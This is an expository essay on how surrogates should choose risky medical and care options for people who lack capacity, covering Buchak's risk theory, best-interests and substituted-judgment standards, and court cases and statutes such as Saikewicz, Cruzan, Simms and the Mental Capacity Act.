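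But a brother who accepts Buchak's view needs to know almost everything he needed to know for substituted judgment, namely how his sister values the outcomes and how much risk she accepts. How much substituted judgment and best interests still differ depends on why her preferences matter to her good. If satisfying them is itself what makes her life go well, there is little difference between the treatment she would prefer and the treatment that is best for her. Makins also allows that her preferences may only be good evidence of what would benefit her, in which case her brother can sometimes have better evidence. For example, if he knows that she has regretted every cautious decision she made about her health, he can conclude that playing safe is bad for her even though she would do it again.

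Buchak also limits deference to the person's wishes. They should be well informed and not irrational, and they shouldn't be for something objectively more harmful than an alternative. A defender of best interests will ask what "objectively more harmful" means for a gamble. If it means a worse average outcome, the limit would rule out deferring to the bold volunteer, so Buchak must mean something narrower, such as an option that is worse however things turn out.

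Buchak also suggests ways to discover a person's attitude to risk. Researchers could offer volunteers hypothetical gambles over health, or ask which risks they have taken recently and whether they endorse having taken them. They could also ask a spouse or doctor how much risk the person usually seeks, which is still possible when the patient is unconscious. Buchak warns that people often have different attitudes in different areas of life, so the sister's habit of keeping all her savings in a bank account is poor evidence of her attitude to risk in surgery.

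Buchak's own theory raises a difficulty, though. If the sister's caution is only her way of pursuing more years of life, it is hard to see how it could make Treatment 2 *bad for her* rather than just different from what she would have chosen. Buchak could answer that respect for the sister requires following her caution anyway, but that would be an argument from autonomy, not an account of her interests.

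### When reasonable attitudes disagree

Buchak later helped develop a different view. In *The value of risky prospects*, an unpublished handout from 2021, she and the philosopher Jacob Nebel considered when one gamble is better for a person than another. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, their answer is that if reasonable attitudes to risk lead to different rankings of two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for the person, whatever that person's own attitude. This looks like a retreat from the HIV paper, where the volunteer's boldness helped make the study good for him.

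Suppose that reasonable attitudes to risk run from r(p) = √p, which is bold, to r(p) = p², which is cautious. Someone at the bold end would find Treatment 2 as bad as losing 0.92 years for certain, and someone at the cautious end would find it as bad as losing 3.42 years. The 2-year loss under Treatment 1 falls between these figures, so on this view neither treatment is better for the sister. If she would lose only six months under Treatment 1, it would be better on every reasonable attitude, and if she would lose four years, Treatment 2 would be.

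This is different from saying that the two treatments are equally good. If they were, any small improvement in one would make it better than the other. But if doctors found a way to reduce the loss under Treatment 1 by a month, bold and cautious people would go on disagreeing, and it would still be indeterminate which treatment was better.

The brother could misuse the freedom this gives him. Suppose he first chooses Treatment 2 over a certain loss of 1 year. Before treatment begins, that alternative becomes unavailable, and he accepts a certain loss of 3 years instead. Neither decision was determinately bad for his sister, since 1 and 3 both fall between 0.92 and 3.42. Yet she loses 3 years when she could have lost 1. No single risk attitude would have led to both choices, so he can avoid the problem by settling on one reasonable attitude and keeping to it, much as Zhao wants people to keep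 to a plan.

Nebel and Buchak's view seems the most defensible for a case as close as Thoma's, at least if the sister is cautious only as a way of pursuing more years of life. (If she minds the risk itself, that is a further drawback of Treatment 2 and should be counted in the value of the outcomes.) Their view also gives both standards a role. The best-interests standard rules out options that are worse on every reasonable attitude to risk. If more than one option is left, substituted judgment lets her brother follow her own attitude out of respect for her, without having to claim that this makes her better off.

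### Prospects and results

Suppose the brother chooses Treatment 2 and his sister loses 18 years. Judged by its result, his decision was against her interests, because she would have had 16 more years with Treatment 1. But it may still have been the best decision available if we judge it by its prospects, meaning the possible results and how likely each was when he chose.

A surrogate has to aim at good prospects, even when that means choosing an option he knows won't have the best result. In a well-known example from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), a doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will certainly relieve it, though not completely. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one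 of the others would have a better result. If acting in a patient's best interests meant choosing whatever would turn out best, the only sensible choice would count as failing the patient.

People still tend to judge decisions by their results, which exposes surrogates to more blame for choosing Treatment 2 than for choosing Treatment 1. About one in ten families that choose Treatment 2 will see a disaster. About nine in ten that choose Treatment 1 will have given up two years to avoid a loss that would never have happened, but nobody will know which families these are. A hospital that reviews only bad results will notice the disasters but not the lost years. A brother who fears blame then has a reason to choose Treatment 1 that has nothing to do with what is good for his sister.

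Some moral philosophers nonetheless think results matter to what we owe one another. Contractualists hold that the rules we live by must be justifiable to each person, but Thoma describes a dispute among them over whether we owe people a justification for the risks those rules expose them to or for how things turn out. Before the treatment, the brother could tell his sister that she has a nine-in-ten chance of losing nothing. If she wakes up having lost 18 years, he can truthfully say that she *had* that chance, but some contractualists would think he owes her more. Those who want to protect her worst-off future self are already considering, when they choose, what they could say to her after a bad outcome.

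### The best option or an acceptable one

In 1997 the philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued that people use the best-interests standard in three ways: as a threshold for deciding when to intervene, as an ideal to aim at, and as a standard of reasonableness for making actual decisions. Despite the standard's name, only the ideal requires a surrogate to find the best option. In an actual decision, a surrogate should choose something that informed people of good will would consider acceptable. Kopelman was responding partly to critics who thought the standard demanded too much. Taken literally, it would require parents to put every small benefit to one child ahead of their other children's needs.

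On Kopelman's reading, the brother may choose either treatment if informed people of good will would accept both. Nebel and Buchak's view would also let him choose either, but the two approaches can disagree about other options. Suppose a third treatment would certainly cost the sister 2 years and 2 months and has no advantage for her over Treatment 1, but is available at a hospital near her brother's children. It is worse for her than Treatment 1, whatever her attitude to risk. If the brother must never choose a worse option for her, he has to reject it. Kopelman's reading might let him accept it if reasonable people would agree that the children's needs justify the extra two months.

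Douglas Diekema, a paediatrician and bioethicist, argued in 2004 that the state should overrule parents' refusal of treatment for a child only when the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. A doctor's belief that another option would be better isn't enough. Diekema added other conditions, including that the harm is imminent, that the refused treatment is necessary and known to work, and that nothing less intrusive would prevent the harm.

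Suppose Thoma's patient is a child, the doctors favour Treatment 2 because it has the better average outcome, and the parents want Treatment 1. Both treatments involve serious harm, since Treatment 1 means a certain loss of two years and Treatment 2 a one-in-ten chance of losing eighteen. Overriding the parents wouldn't clearly protect the child, so the state should leave the decision to them. If instead the parents wanted Treatment 2 and it carried a 60% chance of losing eighteen years, the average loss would be 10.8 years. Even someone with the bold risk function r(p) = √p would refuse it, and the case for intervening would be much stronger.

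Diekema's threshold is meant for deciding when officials should step in, and parents can choose quite badly without crossing it. Parents get this latitude partly because they are responsible for bringing up the child and have a whole family to consider. A brother who decides for an adult sister has a weaker claim to it, so he needs a better excuse than a parent would for choosing the treatment that makes her lose two extra months.

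Requiring only an acceptable option, rather than the best one, doesn't remove the disagreement about risk either. Two officials could agree that a parent's refusal creates a 2% chance that the child will die, and about how bad that would be, but disagree about whether 2% is a significant risk. The more cautious official would intervene at a lower level of risk.

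## How courts and statutes treat risky treatment and care

Judges have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because someone is waiting for treatment or for permission to go without it. They rarely discuss attitudes to risk explicitly, but in several well-known cases the treatment was clearly a gamble, and they had to decide how much the odds mattered.

### A gamble for a man who had never chosen

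Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability and communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed him with an acute leukaemia that is always fatal. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain. Chemotherapy offered a 30–40% chance of remission, probably lasting between 2 and 13 months, and no chance of a cure. On average, that is 0.6 to 5.2 months of remission, before subtracting anything for side effects or the risk of a fatal infection during treatment.

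In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained why it had upheld a probate judge's order that Saikewicz not receive treatment. The probate judge had made the order even though he noted that most people in Saikewicz's position "elect to take the gamble of treatment". The Supreme Judicial Court held that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he were competent, but taking into account that he was incompetent and would remain so.

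This instruction is odd because a court must decide what someone who fully understood the situation would choose for a man who understood almost none of it. But the judges had a good reason for it. Other patients tolerate chemotherapy because they know the reason for the pain. Saikewicz would have felt the pain without knowing why, and staff would probably have had to restrain him while the drugs ran into a vein for 12 or 24 hours a day. The judges wrote that to learn anything from other people's choices, one would have to ask people who knew only that something strange and painful would happen to them, for a benefit they could not comprehend. No one has surveyed people under those conditions.

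The argument is mainly about how bad the treatment would be for Saikewicz, and to a lesser extent about the odds, because restraint could cause complications such as pneumonia. It isn't about his attitude to risk. A psychologist had reported that he was not aware of dangers, so it is doubtful that he had ever weighed one prospect against another. A careful surrogate acting on best interests would have asked the same questions about fear and pain. The guardian ad litem, whom the probate judge had appointed to represent Saikewicz, had recommended not treating him because this would be "in his best interests". The higher court reached the same result but described it as what Saikewicz would have wanted.

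The judges also made treatment the default. A judge who isn't persuaded that the person would have refused life-prolonging treatment must order it, even if treatment is the riskier option.

Massachusetts still uses substituted judgment for what its lawyers call extraordinary treatment. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a judge may decide only after a full hearing, with the person present and entitled to a lawyer. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), a preference the person expressed before the guardianship, while presumably competent, carries great weight. A judge can depart from it if they find that the person lacked capacity when expressing it, or would have reconsidered in the changed circumstances. The second exception gives the mountaineer's surrogate some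 room to argue that the mountaineer would no longer accept dangerous surgery.

### "If it snowed all summer"

New York's highest court rejected the Massachusetts approach for people who have never had capacity. John Storar was 52, with a mental age of about 18 months, and had terminal bladder cancer. By most estimates, he had three to six months to live. He was losing blood steadily and needed a transfusion every 8 to 15 days. His mother, who visited him almost daily, first agreed to the transfusions and then asked the doctors to stop. She believed he would want this because he disliked the transfusions and tried to avoid them.

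Two lower courts agreed with her. The New York Court of Appeals then decided Storar's case in *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981), which also decided another case. The majority called it "unrealistic" to ask what Storar would want if he were competent, and quoted an expert who had compared this to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" It treated him as an infant instead. A parent may choose among reasonable treatments for a child, but may not refuse all treatment for a condition that threatens the child's life. Storar had died by the time of the decision, but the majority held that the transfusions should have continued.

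The different results for Saikewicz and Storar could have come from the treatments rather than from the choice between substituted judgment and best interests. Chemotherapy would probably not have worked for Saikewicz, and it would certainly have made him suffer. The transfusions replaced the blood that Storar was losing, and after them he could usually feed himself, shower and run about. One expert compared the transfusions to food. A court that asked only what was good for each man could have let Saikewicz go without chemotherapy and continued Storar's transfusions.

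Judge Jones, dissenting in part, pointed out that the trial court had made no clear finding that transfusions would prolong Storar's life. It had estimated that he would live two to six months with or without them, and had found that staff had recently needed to tie down his arm. If those findings were right, the transfusions imposed a burden for an uncertain benefit, and his mother's request to stop them looks much more reasonable.

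The majority seem right that there was no decision to reconstruct. But a man of 52 has likes and dislikes that a surrogate can observe, and the majority dismissed Storar's aversion as what one would expect from someone "with an infant's mentality". New York has since given surrogates wider powers by statute.

The other patient in the case was Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who was in a permanent vegetative state. He had discussed the Quinlan case with his community and said that he would not want a respirator in those circumstances. He repeated this a couple of months before the operation in which he lost consciousness. The judges required clear and convincing evidence of his wishes, the highest standard of proof in civil cases, and found that he met it because his condition was identical to the one he had discussed. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court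 allowed states to insist on this standard. Few people state in advance what odds they would accept, so a surrogate could rarely prove that a patient would have been willing to take a risk.

### Forty per cent for a child

In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), the Supreme Court of Delaware considered the state's request for custody of a three-year-old boy so that a hospital could treat his advanced Burkitt's lymphoma, a very aggressive cancer. His parents were Christian Scientists and wanted to rely on prayer. His doctor expected him to die within six to eight months without treatment, and gave him at best a 40% chance of survival with it. The treatment was at least six months of intensive chemotherapy, which would bring him close to death in each cycle and could kill him.

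The Family Court granted custody, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision on the day it heard the appeal. Its judges later explained that they had to use their own objective judgment of Colin's best interests because he was too young to have an informed view. They considered his chances with and without treatment, and what the treatment would do to him. They also gave great weight to his parents' authority. In their view, the state's interest in forcing treatment on a child weakens as the treatment's risks rise and its benefits fall.

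They compared Colin's odds with those in earlier cases where American courts had let the state intervene:

| Case | Chance of success | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Eric B.* (California) | 60% survival | monitoring after earlier treatment, with minimal risk |
| *Custody of a Minor* (Massachusetts) | "substantial" chance of cure | mild chemotherapy |
| *Willmann* (Ohio) | at least 60% survival | surgery to remove an arm and part of the shoulder |
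| *Hamilton* (Tennessee) | at least 80% temporary remission, 25–50% long-term cure | cancer treatment, intensity not described |
| *Long Island Jewish Medical Center* (New York) | 75% short-term remission, 25–30% cure | chemotherapy with blood transfusions |

These figures don't show that a 40% chance is too low. The chance of cure was lower in the New York case, and the Tennessee range goes well below 40%, though the cases don't all use "cure" and "survival" in the same way. The Delaware judges treated the New York case as different because the family there objected only to the transfusions. So the harshness of Colin's treatment and the strength of his parents' objection were at least as important as the percentage.

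Caution about losing years of life doesn't explain the decision either. Suppose success would have given Colin 70 more years and failure would have killed him immediately. Someone with the cautious risk function r(p) = p² gives a 40% chance a weight of 16%, and so values the treatment at about 11 years of life, compared with about seven months without it. Refusal would look better only if the exponent were above 5. One can defend the result as best for Colin only if one thinks the suffering outweighed more than ten years of life. Otherwise the defense has to rest on his parents' right to decide.

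The judges relied on both. They described the treatment as painful, dangerous and likely to fail, and objected that the doctor also wanted Colin to live in a foster home after the first phases of treatment. Delaware's neglect laws also exempted parents who treated a child by prayer. The judgment is therefore better evidence of when an American state may overrule parents than of which gamble is best for a child. Diekema's test also concerns when the state may intervene, but many people who use such a test would think a 40% chance of saving a child from near-certain death justified intervention.

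### An untested drug with little to lose

Jonathan Simms was 18 and another patient, JA, was 16 when their parents asked the English High Court to approve a treatment that no one had tried on a human. Both had probable variant CJD, a fatal brain disease. Surgeons would insert a tube into the brain to deliver pentosan polysulphate, a drug that doctors in some countries already used for other conditions. In a Japanese experiment, infected mice that received a medium dose from day 42 lived about 40% longer than untreated mice. Five dogs given higher doses died after seizures.

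In the England and Wales High Court's *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), the neurosurgeon who proposed the treatment put the risk of a brain haemorrhage at no more than 5%. A haemorrhage could cause anything from a short headache to death, or leave the patients alive but less able to enjoy life. Nobody could quantify the benefit. The treatment might improve their condition slightly, stop it getting worse for a while, prolong their lives or do nothing. One of the three English specialists thought that, on balance, the treatment was not in their interests.

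The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, approved the treatment. She took best interests to include emotional and other welfare as well as medical benefit. Both patients still enjoyed music or outings and the company of their families, so even a slightly longer life was worth having. They were certain to die soon without treatment, there was no alternative, and she thought they had "very little to lose". Harrington's summary of the decision in *Deciding Best Interests* (2003) also highlights the dire prognosis.

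Nobody can calculate an average outcome without knowing the chance of success, so the judge's reasoning depends on how bad the worst result would be compared with doing nothing. This resembles Hecht's argument that a gamble is easier to justify to someone when all the options are bad. The patients had little time left, but a fatal haemorrhage would still have taken the remaining months that the judge had just found worth preserving.

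Both sets of parents testified that their child would probably have chosen to try the treatment. When the judge considered whether responsible doctors could offer it, she wrote that patients who can't consent should not miss the chance of a pioneering treatment if they would have been likely to accept it. This made substituted judgment part of a best-interests decision, but the patients' likely choice didn't settle the matter by itself, and the judge's only evidence of it was the parents' testimony.

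Butler-Sloss also gave weight to how a refusal would affect the families. Thoma worried that a brother who counts his own distress would be choosing partly for his own sake, but she openly allowed relatives' distress to count in finely balanced cases. One could defend her on the grounds that the patients loved and depended on their families, which makes the families' distress relevant to the patients' welfare, though less obviously after the patients have died.

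On the day of the judgment, the hospital's committee declined to allow the treatment, so the Department of Health had to look for another hospital. Simms received the drug in 2003. *Second vCJD patient to receive experimental treatment* (Dyer, 2003) reports that the same judge authorised it later that year for an 18-year-old known as M. The Independent's *Father's legal fight wins son time, but raises ethical issues* reported that after eight months Simms's condition appeared to have stabilised and that he hadn't had the bleeding the experts feared. This result doesn't show that the risk was worth taking when the judge approved it.

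English judges have used her reasoning since. A man known as KG, who had sporadic CJD, wanted to try PRN100, a drug with some support from animal studies. His case was easier than *Simms* because he had said what he wanted. Family Law's *Family seeks court's approval for administration of treatment* lists the factors in favour, starting with his own wish and then his family's, and including the possibility of "unquantifiable benefit", a phrase from *Simms*. Mental Health Law Online reports that the judge approved the treatment without hesitation.

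### Safety and happiness

Most of the risks that surrogates take or refuse come from decisions about daily life, such as whether someone may live alone, go out unaccompanied or keep seeing a difficult partner, rather than from experimental drugs. The best-known English statement on these risks comes from Mr Justice Munby in *Local Authority X v MM* (2007). MM was a woman with schizophrenia and a learning disability who had been in a relationship with the same man for many years. The local authority responsible for her care thought he was bad for her and wanted to control their contact.

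Munby asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" He accepted that vulnerable people face extra risks and may be less able to cope with them, but he thought carers should balance a person's safety against their happiness and tolerate manageable risks.

Munby's point is fairly modest as decision theory. He was reminding carers to count unhappiness as a harm, and to notice that the safer option often makes it certain. Moving an old man into a care home to prevent a fall is certain to take away his home, but it only lowers his chance of injury. Even a cautious person could refuse that exchange. The passage doesn't require the carer to adopt the old man's own attitude to risk, although a carer who knew that he had always taken chances would have a better idea of how miserable supervision would make him.

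In 2014, District Judge Eldergill ruled on the case of Manuela Sykes, an 89-year-old former political campaigner with dementia. She was living in a care home against her wishes and wanted to return to her flat. He approved a one-month trial at home. A trial is sensible when nobody knows how a risk will turn out, because it limits the harm and produces evidence, but a surrogate can't try out an operation in this way.

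### Four designs

Statutes must guide thousands of surrogates, most of whom will never see a judge. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission drafts model acts, which take effect only in states that adopt them. Its 2017 guardianship act requires a guardian to make the decision the adult would make if able, based on the adult's past and present preferences, values and actions, unless that decision would unreasonably harm or endanger the adult's welfare or interests. In that case, or if the guardian can't work out what the adult would decide, the guardian must act in the adult's best interests.

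A guardian could read "unreasonably" in two ways. He could compare average outcomes and treat any gamble with a worse average as unreasonable, which would rule out most of the choices that set a bold person apart. Or he could ask whether some reasonable attitude to risk would favour the gamble, as Nebel and Buchak's view of prospects suggests. Either reading would allow Treatment 2 for a bold sister, because it has the better average. Only the second would allow joining Buchak's HIV study. The second reading fits the act better, because the act otherwise puts the adult's likely decision first.

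The Commission's health-care decisions act of 2023 is more permissive. It covers agents whom patients appoint and relatives who decide by default. They must follow the patient's instructions or, where there are none, the patient's known goals and wishes. Only if they can't find out what the patient wanted do they decide by best interests, and they must then give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, including without words. The duty has no separate exception for dangerous choices. A daughter who knows that her father would have taken a risky operation can therefore accept it for him, although doctors may still refuse to provide care that falls below accepted standards. A guardian under the 2017 act, however, would have to consider whether the operation endangers him unreasonably.

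England and Wales use one standard for everyone who lacks capacity. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a decision must be in the person's best interests. The decision-maker has to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would have influenced their decision, and anything else they would probably have considered. The section doesn't rank these factors. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended giving particular weight to the person's wishes, but Parliament left this out when it amended the Act in 2019.

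The leading case on section 4 is *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court's first decision on the Act. David James had been in hospital for months, dependent on a ventilator, and the hospital wanted permission to withhold certain treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. The trial judge refused because James still enjoyed seeing his family. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision after his condition deteriorated, and he died soon afterwards. The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal's result but preferred the trial judge's approach. Lady Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". She rejected measuring his wishes by what a reasonable patient would think.

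That removes much of the old contrast between substituted judgment and best interests. If this patient would have wanted a burdensome treatment with a small chance of success, an English judge has to take that seriously, even if a reasonable patient might refuse it. But Lady Hale added that the patient's wishes need not prevail, since even patients with capacity can't always have what they want. They can refuse treatment, but can't insist on one that doctors won't offer.

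The law on advance decisions has the same asymmetry. In England, doctors must obey a valid advance refusal of treatment, such as a dangerous operation, if it covers the situation. They only have to consider an advance request for treatment.

The Act also protects capable people who make unwise decisions, because making one isn't by itself proof of incapacity. A man with capacity may go home to steep stairs and a gas cooker against everyone's advice. If he loses capacity the following month, his wish to be at home becomes one factor among several, even though neither the risk nor his attitude to it has changed.

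Judges can weigh those factors very differently. In 2023 the Court of Protection, which hears these cases, ruled that doctors should not feed a young woman with severe anorexia, whom it called Patricia, against her wishes. Her family asked the court to reconsider, and in August 2025 Mrs Justice Arbuthnot ended the earlier orders so that doctors could treat Patricia despite her objections. Both judges were applying section 4. Respecting her refusal risked her life, while overriding it meant force and distress with no guarantee of recovery, and section 4 doesn't specify how to weigh these risks against each other.

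### Will and preferences

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities may go further than any of these statutes. Article 12 requires countries to respect the will and preferences of disabled people when they exercise legal capacity. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that best interests is not an acceptable standard for adults. It said supporters should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" if significant efforts fail to reveal what someone wants. It added that protection against undue influence must respect a person's right to take risks and make mistakes.

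This is the clearest endorsement of risk-taking in any of the designs. It also suits people like Storar better than the New York judgment did, because a person who never had capacity can still have preferences. His supporters would start with his dislike of the needle and his evident enjoyment of being up and about, and work out which mattered more to him.

Psychiatrists have raised some of the strongest objections. George Szmukler argued in *World Psychiatry* in 2019 that a person's will, meaning their deeper and more settled commitments, can conflict with their preferences, which may be passing desires or symptoms. If a man has always valued his health but now refuses treatment because of a delusion, a supporter can't respect both his will and his preference. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's reading could undermine other rights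 of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health and life.

Interpretation also needs evidence. Saikewicz's supporters could have observed that he disliked pain and strange places, but this would not have told them whether a one-in-three chance of a few more months was worth it to him. They would have had to make that judgment themselves, and might then have presented it as an interpretation of his will. A best-interests decision at least makes clear that the judgment is the decision-maker's.

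The committee's reading doesn't bind national courts, and several governments dispute it. Britain ratified the convention but kept its best-interests test. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

One way to compare the designs is to imagine a farmer with dementia who wants to go home. He has fallen on his stairs twice, and he always used to say he would rather die in the farmhouse than live safely anywhere else.

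| Design | Can the decision-maker let him take the risk? |
|---|---|
| US guardianship act (2017) | Yes, unless going home would endanger him unreasonably |
| US health-care decisions act (2023) | For health-care decisions, yes, if his wishes are known |
| Mental Capacity Act, section 4 | Yes, if it is in his best interests overall, with his wishes as an important factor |
| UN convention, on the committee's reading | Yes, because his will and preferences should govern |

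The ranking changes for the mountaineer, who was bold once and is frightened now. The UN committee would begin with what she wants today. Section 4 and the 2017 act both require a surrogate to consider her past and present wishes, but neither has a rule for choosing between them. The 2023 act gives her present communications priority only when the surrogate can't find out her goals and wishes. Someone who knew her well might therefore give her old boldness more weight than a stranger would, and agree to an operation she is now trying to refuse.

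## Choosing when the person's preferences are unknown

The American model acts, the Mental Capacity Act and the UN convention all give weight to what the person wants or once wanted, but often nobody knows what that is. The patient may have no family, or may never have had capacity, or her relatives may remember her other views but not how she felt about taking risks. Whoever chooses her treatment then needs a default. One way to compare defaults is by the mistakes each one leads to and how bad those mistakes are.

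### Mistakes that someone can still correct

American courts deal with missing evidence partly by deciding who has to prove what. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), a car accident had left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked hospital staff to stop feeding her through a tube, but the hospital refused without a court's approval. The main evidence of her wishes was that she had told a housemate she wouldn't want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. Missouri's highest court found this unreliable and required clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require this standard of proof.

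The U.S. Supreme Court majority compared the two possible errors. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, the patient stays as she is. That mistake may later be corrected or matter less, because new evidence of her wishes may turn up, medicine or the law may change, or she may die anyway. If doctors wrongly stop treatment, she dies and nobody can correct the mistake. Missouri could therefore place more of the risk of error on the people who wanted to stop treatment.

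Any standard of proof for ending treatment implies a view about how bad it is to end treatment wrongly compared with continuing it wrongly. If ending it wrongly is three times as bad, a court that wants to minimize expected harm should end treatment only if it is more than 75% sure that the patient would refuse it. If the two errors are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough. Judges don't usually attach a number to "clear and convincing" evidence, but the standard is well above 50%.

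Justice Brennan, dissenting, replied that from the patient's point of view a mistake in either direction is irrevocable. If Cruzan would have refused the feeding tube, keeping it in place prolonged an existence she thought degrading, drew out her family's suffering and spoiled the memory she would leave behind. A later ruling could stop the harm but couldn't undo what had already been done.

What happened next makes both arguments look stronger. Later in 1990, former colleagues of Cruzan's came forward with accounts of other conversations with her. A Missouri judge found that the evidence was now clear and convincing, and she died that December after doctors removed the tube. New evidence had turned up, as the majority had said it might. But almost eight years had passed since the accident, and if the new witnesses were right, she had spent them in a condition she would have refused. Brennan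 seems right that continuing treatment while waiting could do harm. A weaker version of the majority's point still holds, because a mistake is usually less bad if someone can cut it short.

The U.S. Supreme Court also held that a state may choose to defer only to the patient's own wishes and need not let close relatives decide, even relatives as well qualified as Cruzan's parents. The LSU Law Center's *The U.S. Supreme Court's Ruling* compares Missouri's demand for proof with the rule against oral testimony about wills. States adopted that rule because a dead person can't contest what others claim she wanted, and neither can a patient in a persistent vegetative state. The comparison explains why a court would distrust weak evidence, but a court that rejects the evidence still needs a default, such as a statutory list of heirs for property or, in Cruzan's case, continued treatment.

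A default is harder to find for Thoma's two treatments. The brother can't keep things as they are while he waits for evidence, since his sister's condition is life-threatening and neither treatment can be undone. A court could tell him to choose Treatment 1 unless he had clear proof that she would gamble, but it would first have to explain why a certain loss of 2 years is the right default.

### The Risk Principle

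Under Buchak's Risk Principle, a surrogate who doesn't know the person's risk attitude starts with the most risk-averse reasonable one. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) also describes the principle as a presumption that someone wouldn't take a risk unless all reasonable people would. She applies it to climate policy because nobody can ask people in the future how much risk they would have accepted.

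*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) quotes an example from Buchak's essay. She imagines driving a carpool and discovering that the seatbelts in the back don't work. She would need everyone's permission to drive them in that car. But she wouldn't need their permission to fix the seatbelts and arrive late, even if it turned out that they would all have preferred to ride without them.

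Most people would probably agree about the carpool, but being late usually does little harm. If the repair would make one passenger miss the last flight to see her dying father, the driver ought to ask her before starting it. The example therefore shows that nobody needs permission to impose a small burden for the sake of safety. It gives much less support to choosing Treatment 1, where the safer choice means giving up two years of someone's life.

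In another of Buchak's examples, the safe choice means giving up more. An acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either for yourself but should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Learning that most people would use heat shouldn't change your mind if a sizeable minority would refuse. She contrasts this with buying him an ice cream, where learning that most people prefer chocolate could reasonably affect what you buy.

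Buchak defends erring towards caution by considering what you could say to the acquaintance afterwards. If you used ice and he had a spasm, you could tell him that heat might have caused him intense pain. If you used heat and he had a pulled muscle, it would sound irresponsible to answer that he might have had a spasm. She concludes that people who end up worse off are owed a stronger justification than people who merely miss something better. The latter are still owed some justification, so she doesn't recommend looking only at the worst case. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* objects that Buchak doesn't explain why erring towards caution should be better than erring towards boldness, and Clatterbuck and colleagues make the same complaint. This is a little unfair, given the explanation above.

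But this explanation depends on an intuition about which answers sound responsible, and someone who doubts the Risk Principle may doubt that intuition too. The intuition is strongest when one outcome is intense pain and the other is moderate pain that will pass. It is weaker when the cautious choice takes something large from the patient, because "you might have lost eighteen years" is not obviously a sufficient answer to someone who has lost two years for nothing.

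It is also hard in practice to say how cautious a person can be before it becomes unreasonable. Buchak uses r(p) = p² to illustrate risk aversion but doesn't claim that it marks the limit. In her example of too much caution, success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth 0. She thinks it is unreasonable to choose law if you have a 98% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. That is surely right, but among risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, it excludes only those with a k above about 227, which give almost all the weight to the worst case.

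The brother needs a much tighter limit than that. If the most cautious reasonable k is 1.2, the Risk Principle requires him to accept a guaranteed loss of up to about 2.1 years to spare his sister the gamble in Treatment 2. If it is 2, he must accept up to 3.4 years, and if it is 3, up to 4.9. Two surrogates who follow the principle but set different limits could disagree about most of the difficult cases.

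The limit matters less over a long series of small decisions, where a guardian can usually go by averages for the reasons Zhao gives.

### Missed chances

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Risk Principle in a report on how AI agents should handle risk, but their main objection applies to any surrogate. They think Buchak's defence considers the harm of exposing people to worse outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of better ones. They imagine a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The planner's strategy is less likely to lose money than the one the client would have chosen, so he can hardly complain about a loss. But it is also less likely to produce a large gain, and they think he can complain about that, because he has missed a chance at something he values.

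They add that past and future income are the same kind of good, so it is unclear why losing one should be much worse than failing to get the other. Anyone who assumes that it is worse is already strongly risk-averse, and that is the attitude Buchak is trying to justify.

This objection works better against the carpool example than against the formula. With r(p) = p², the sister's 90% chance of losing nothing still gets a weight of 81%, so a surrogate who follows the Risk Principle counts the better outcome and would accept a gamble that offered a large enough gain. The objection does challenge giving that chance a weight of 81% when the sister herself might have given it 90%. Buchak needs a reason for this lower weight that would satisfy someone who isn't already cautious.

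Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking whether it is worse to make cautious choices for a bold person or bold choices for a cautious person. They compare this to choosing a test for tuberculosis. Kit A wrongly diagnoses 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of infected people, while Kit B wrongly diagnoses 10% and misses 1%. If missing an infection is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily, Kit B looks better.

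How often each mistake happens also matters. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people tested have tuberculosis. On average, Kit B finds about one more of them than Kit A does, but it also wrongly diagnoses 89 more healthy people. Kit B is then the better choice only if missing an infection is at least about 100 times as bad as treating a healthy person. Similarly, a surrogate who wants to avoid the worse kind of mistake about a patient's attitude to risk needs some idea of how many patients are cautious, as well as how much the mistake would matter to them. The Risk Principle leaves out how many patients are cautious.

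### People with little to lose

Hecht's argument, which Thoma turned against Bovens, was originally about people whose risk attitude nobody knows, so it directly challenges the Risk Principle. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Hecht thinks that everyone is entitled to a minimally decent life, and that a surrogate may take a bold gamble for someone if it could lift them above that level.

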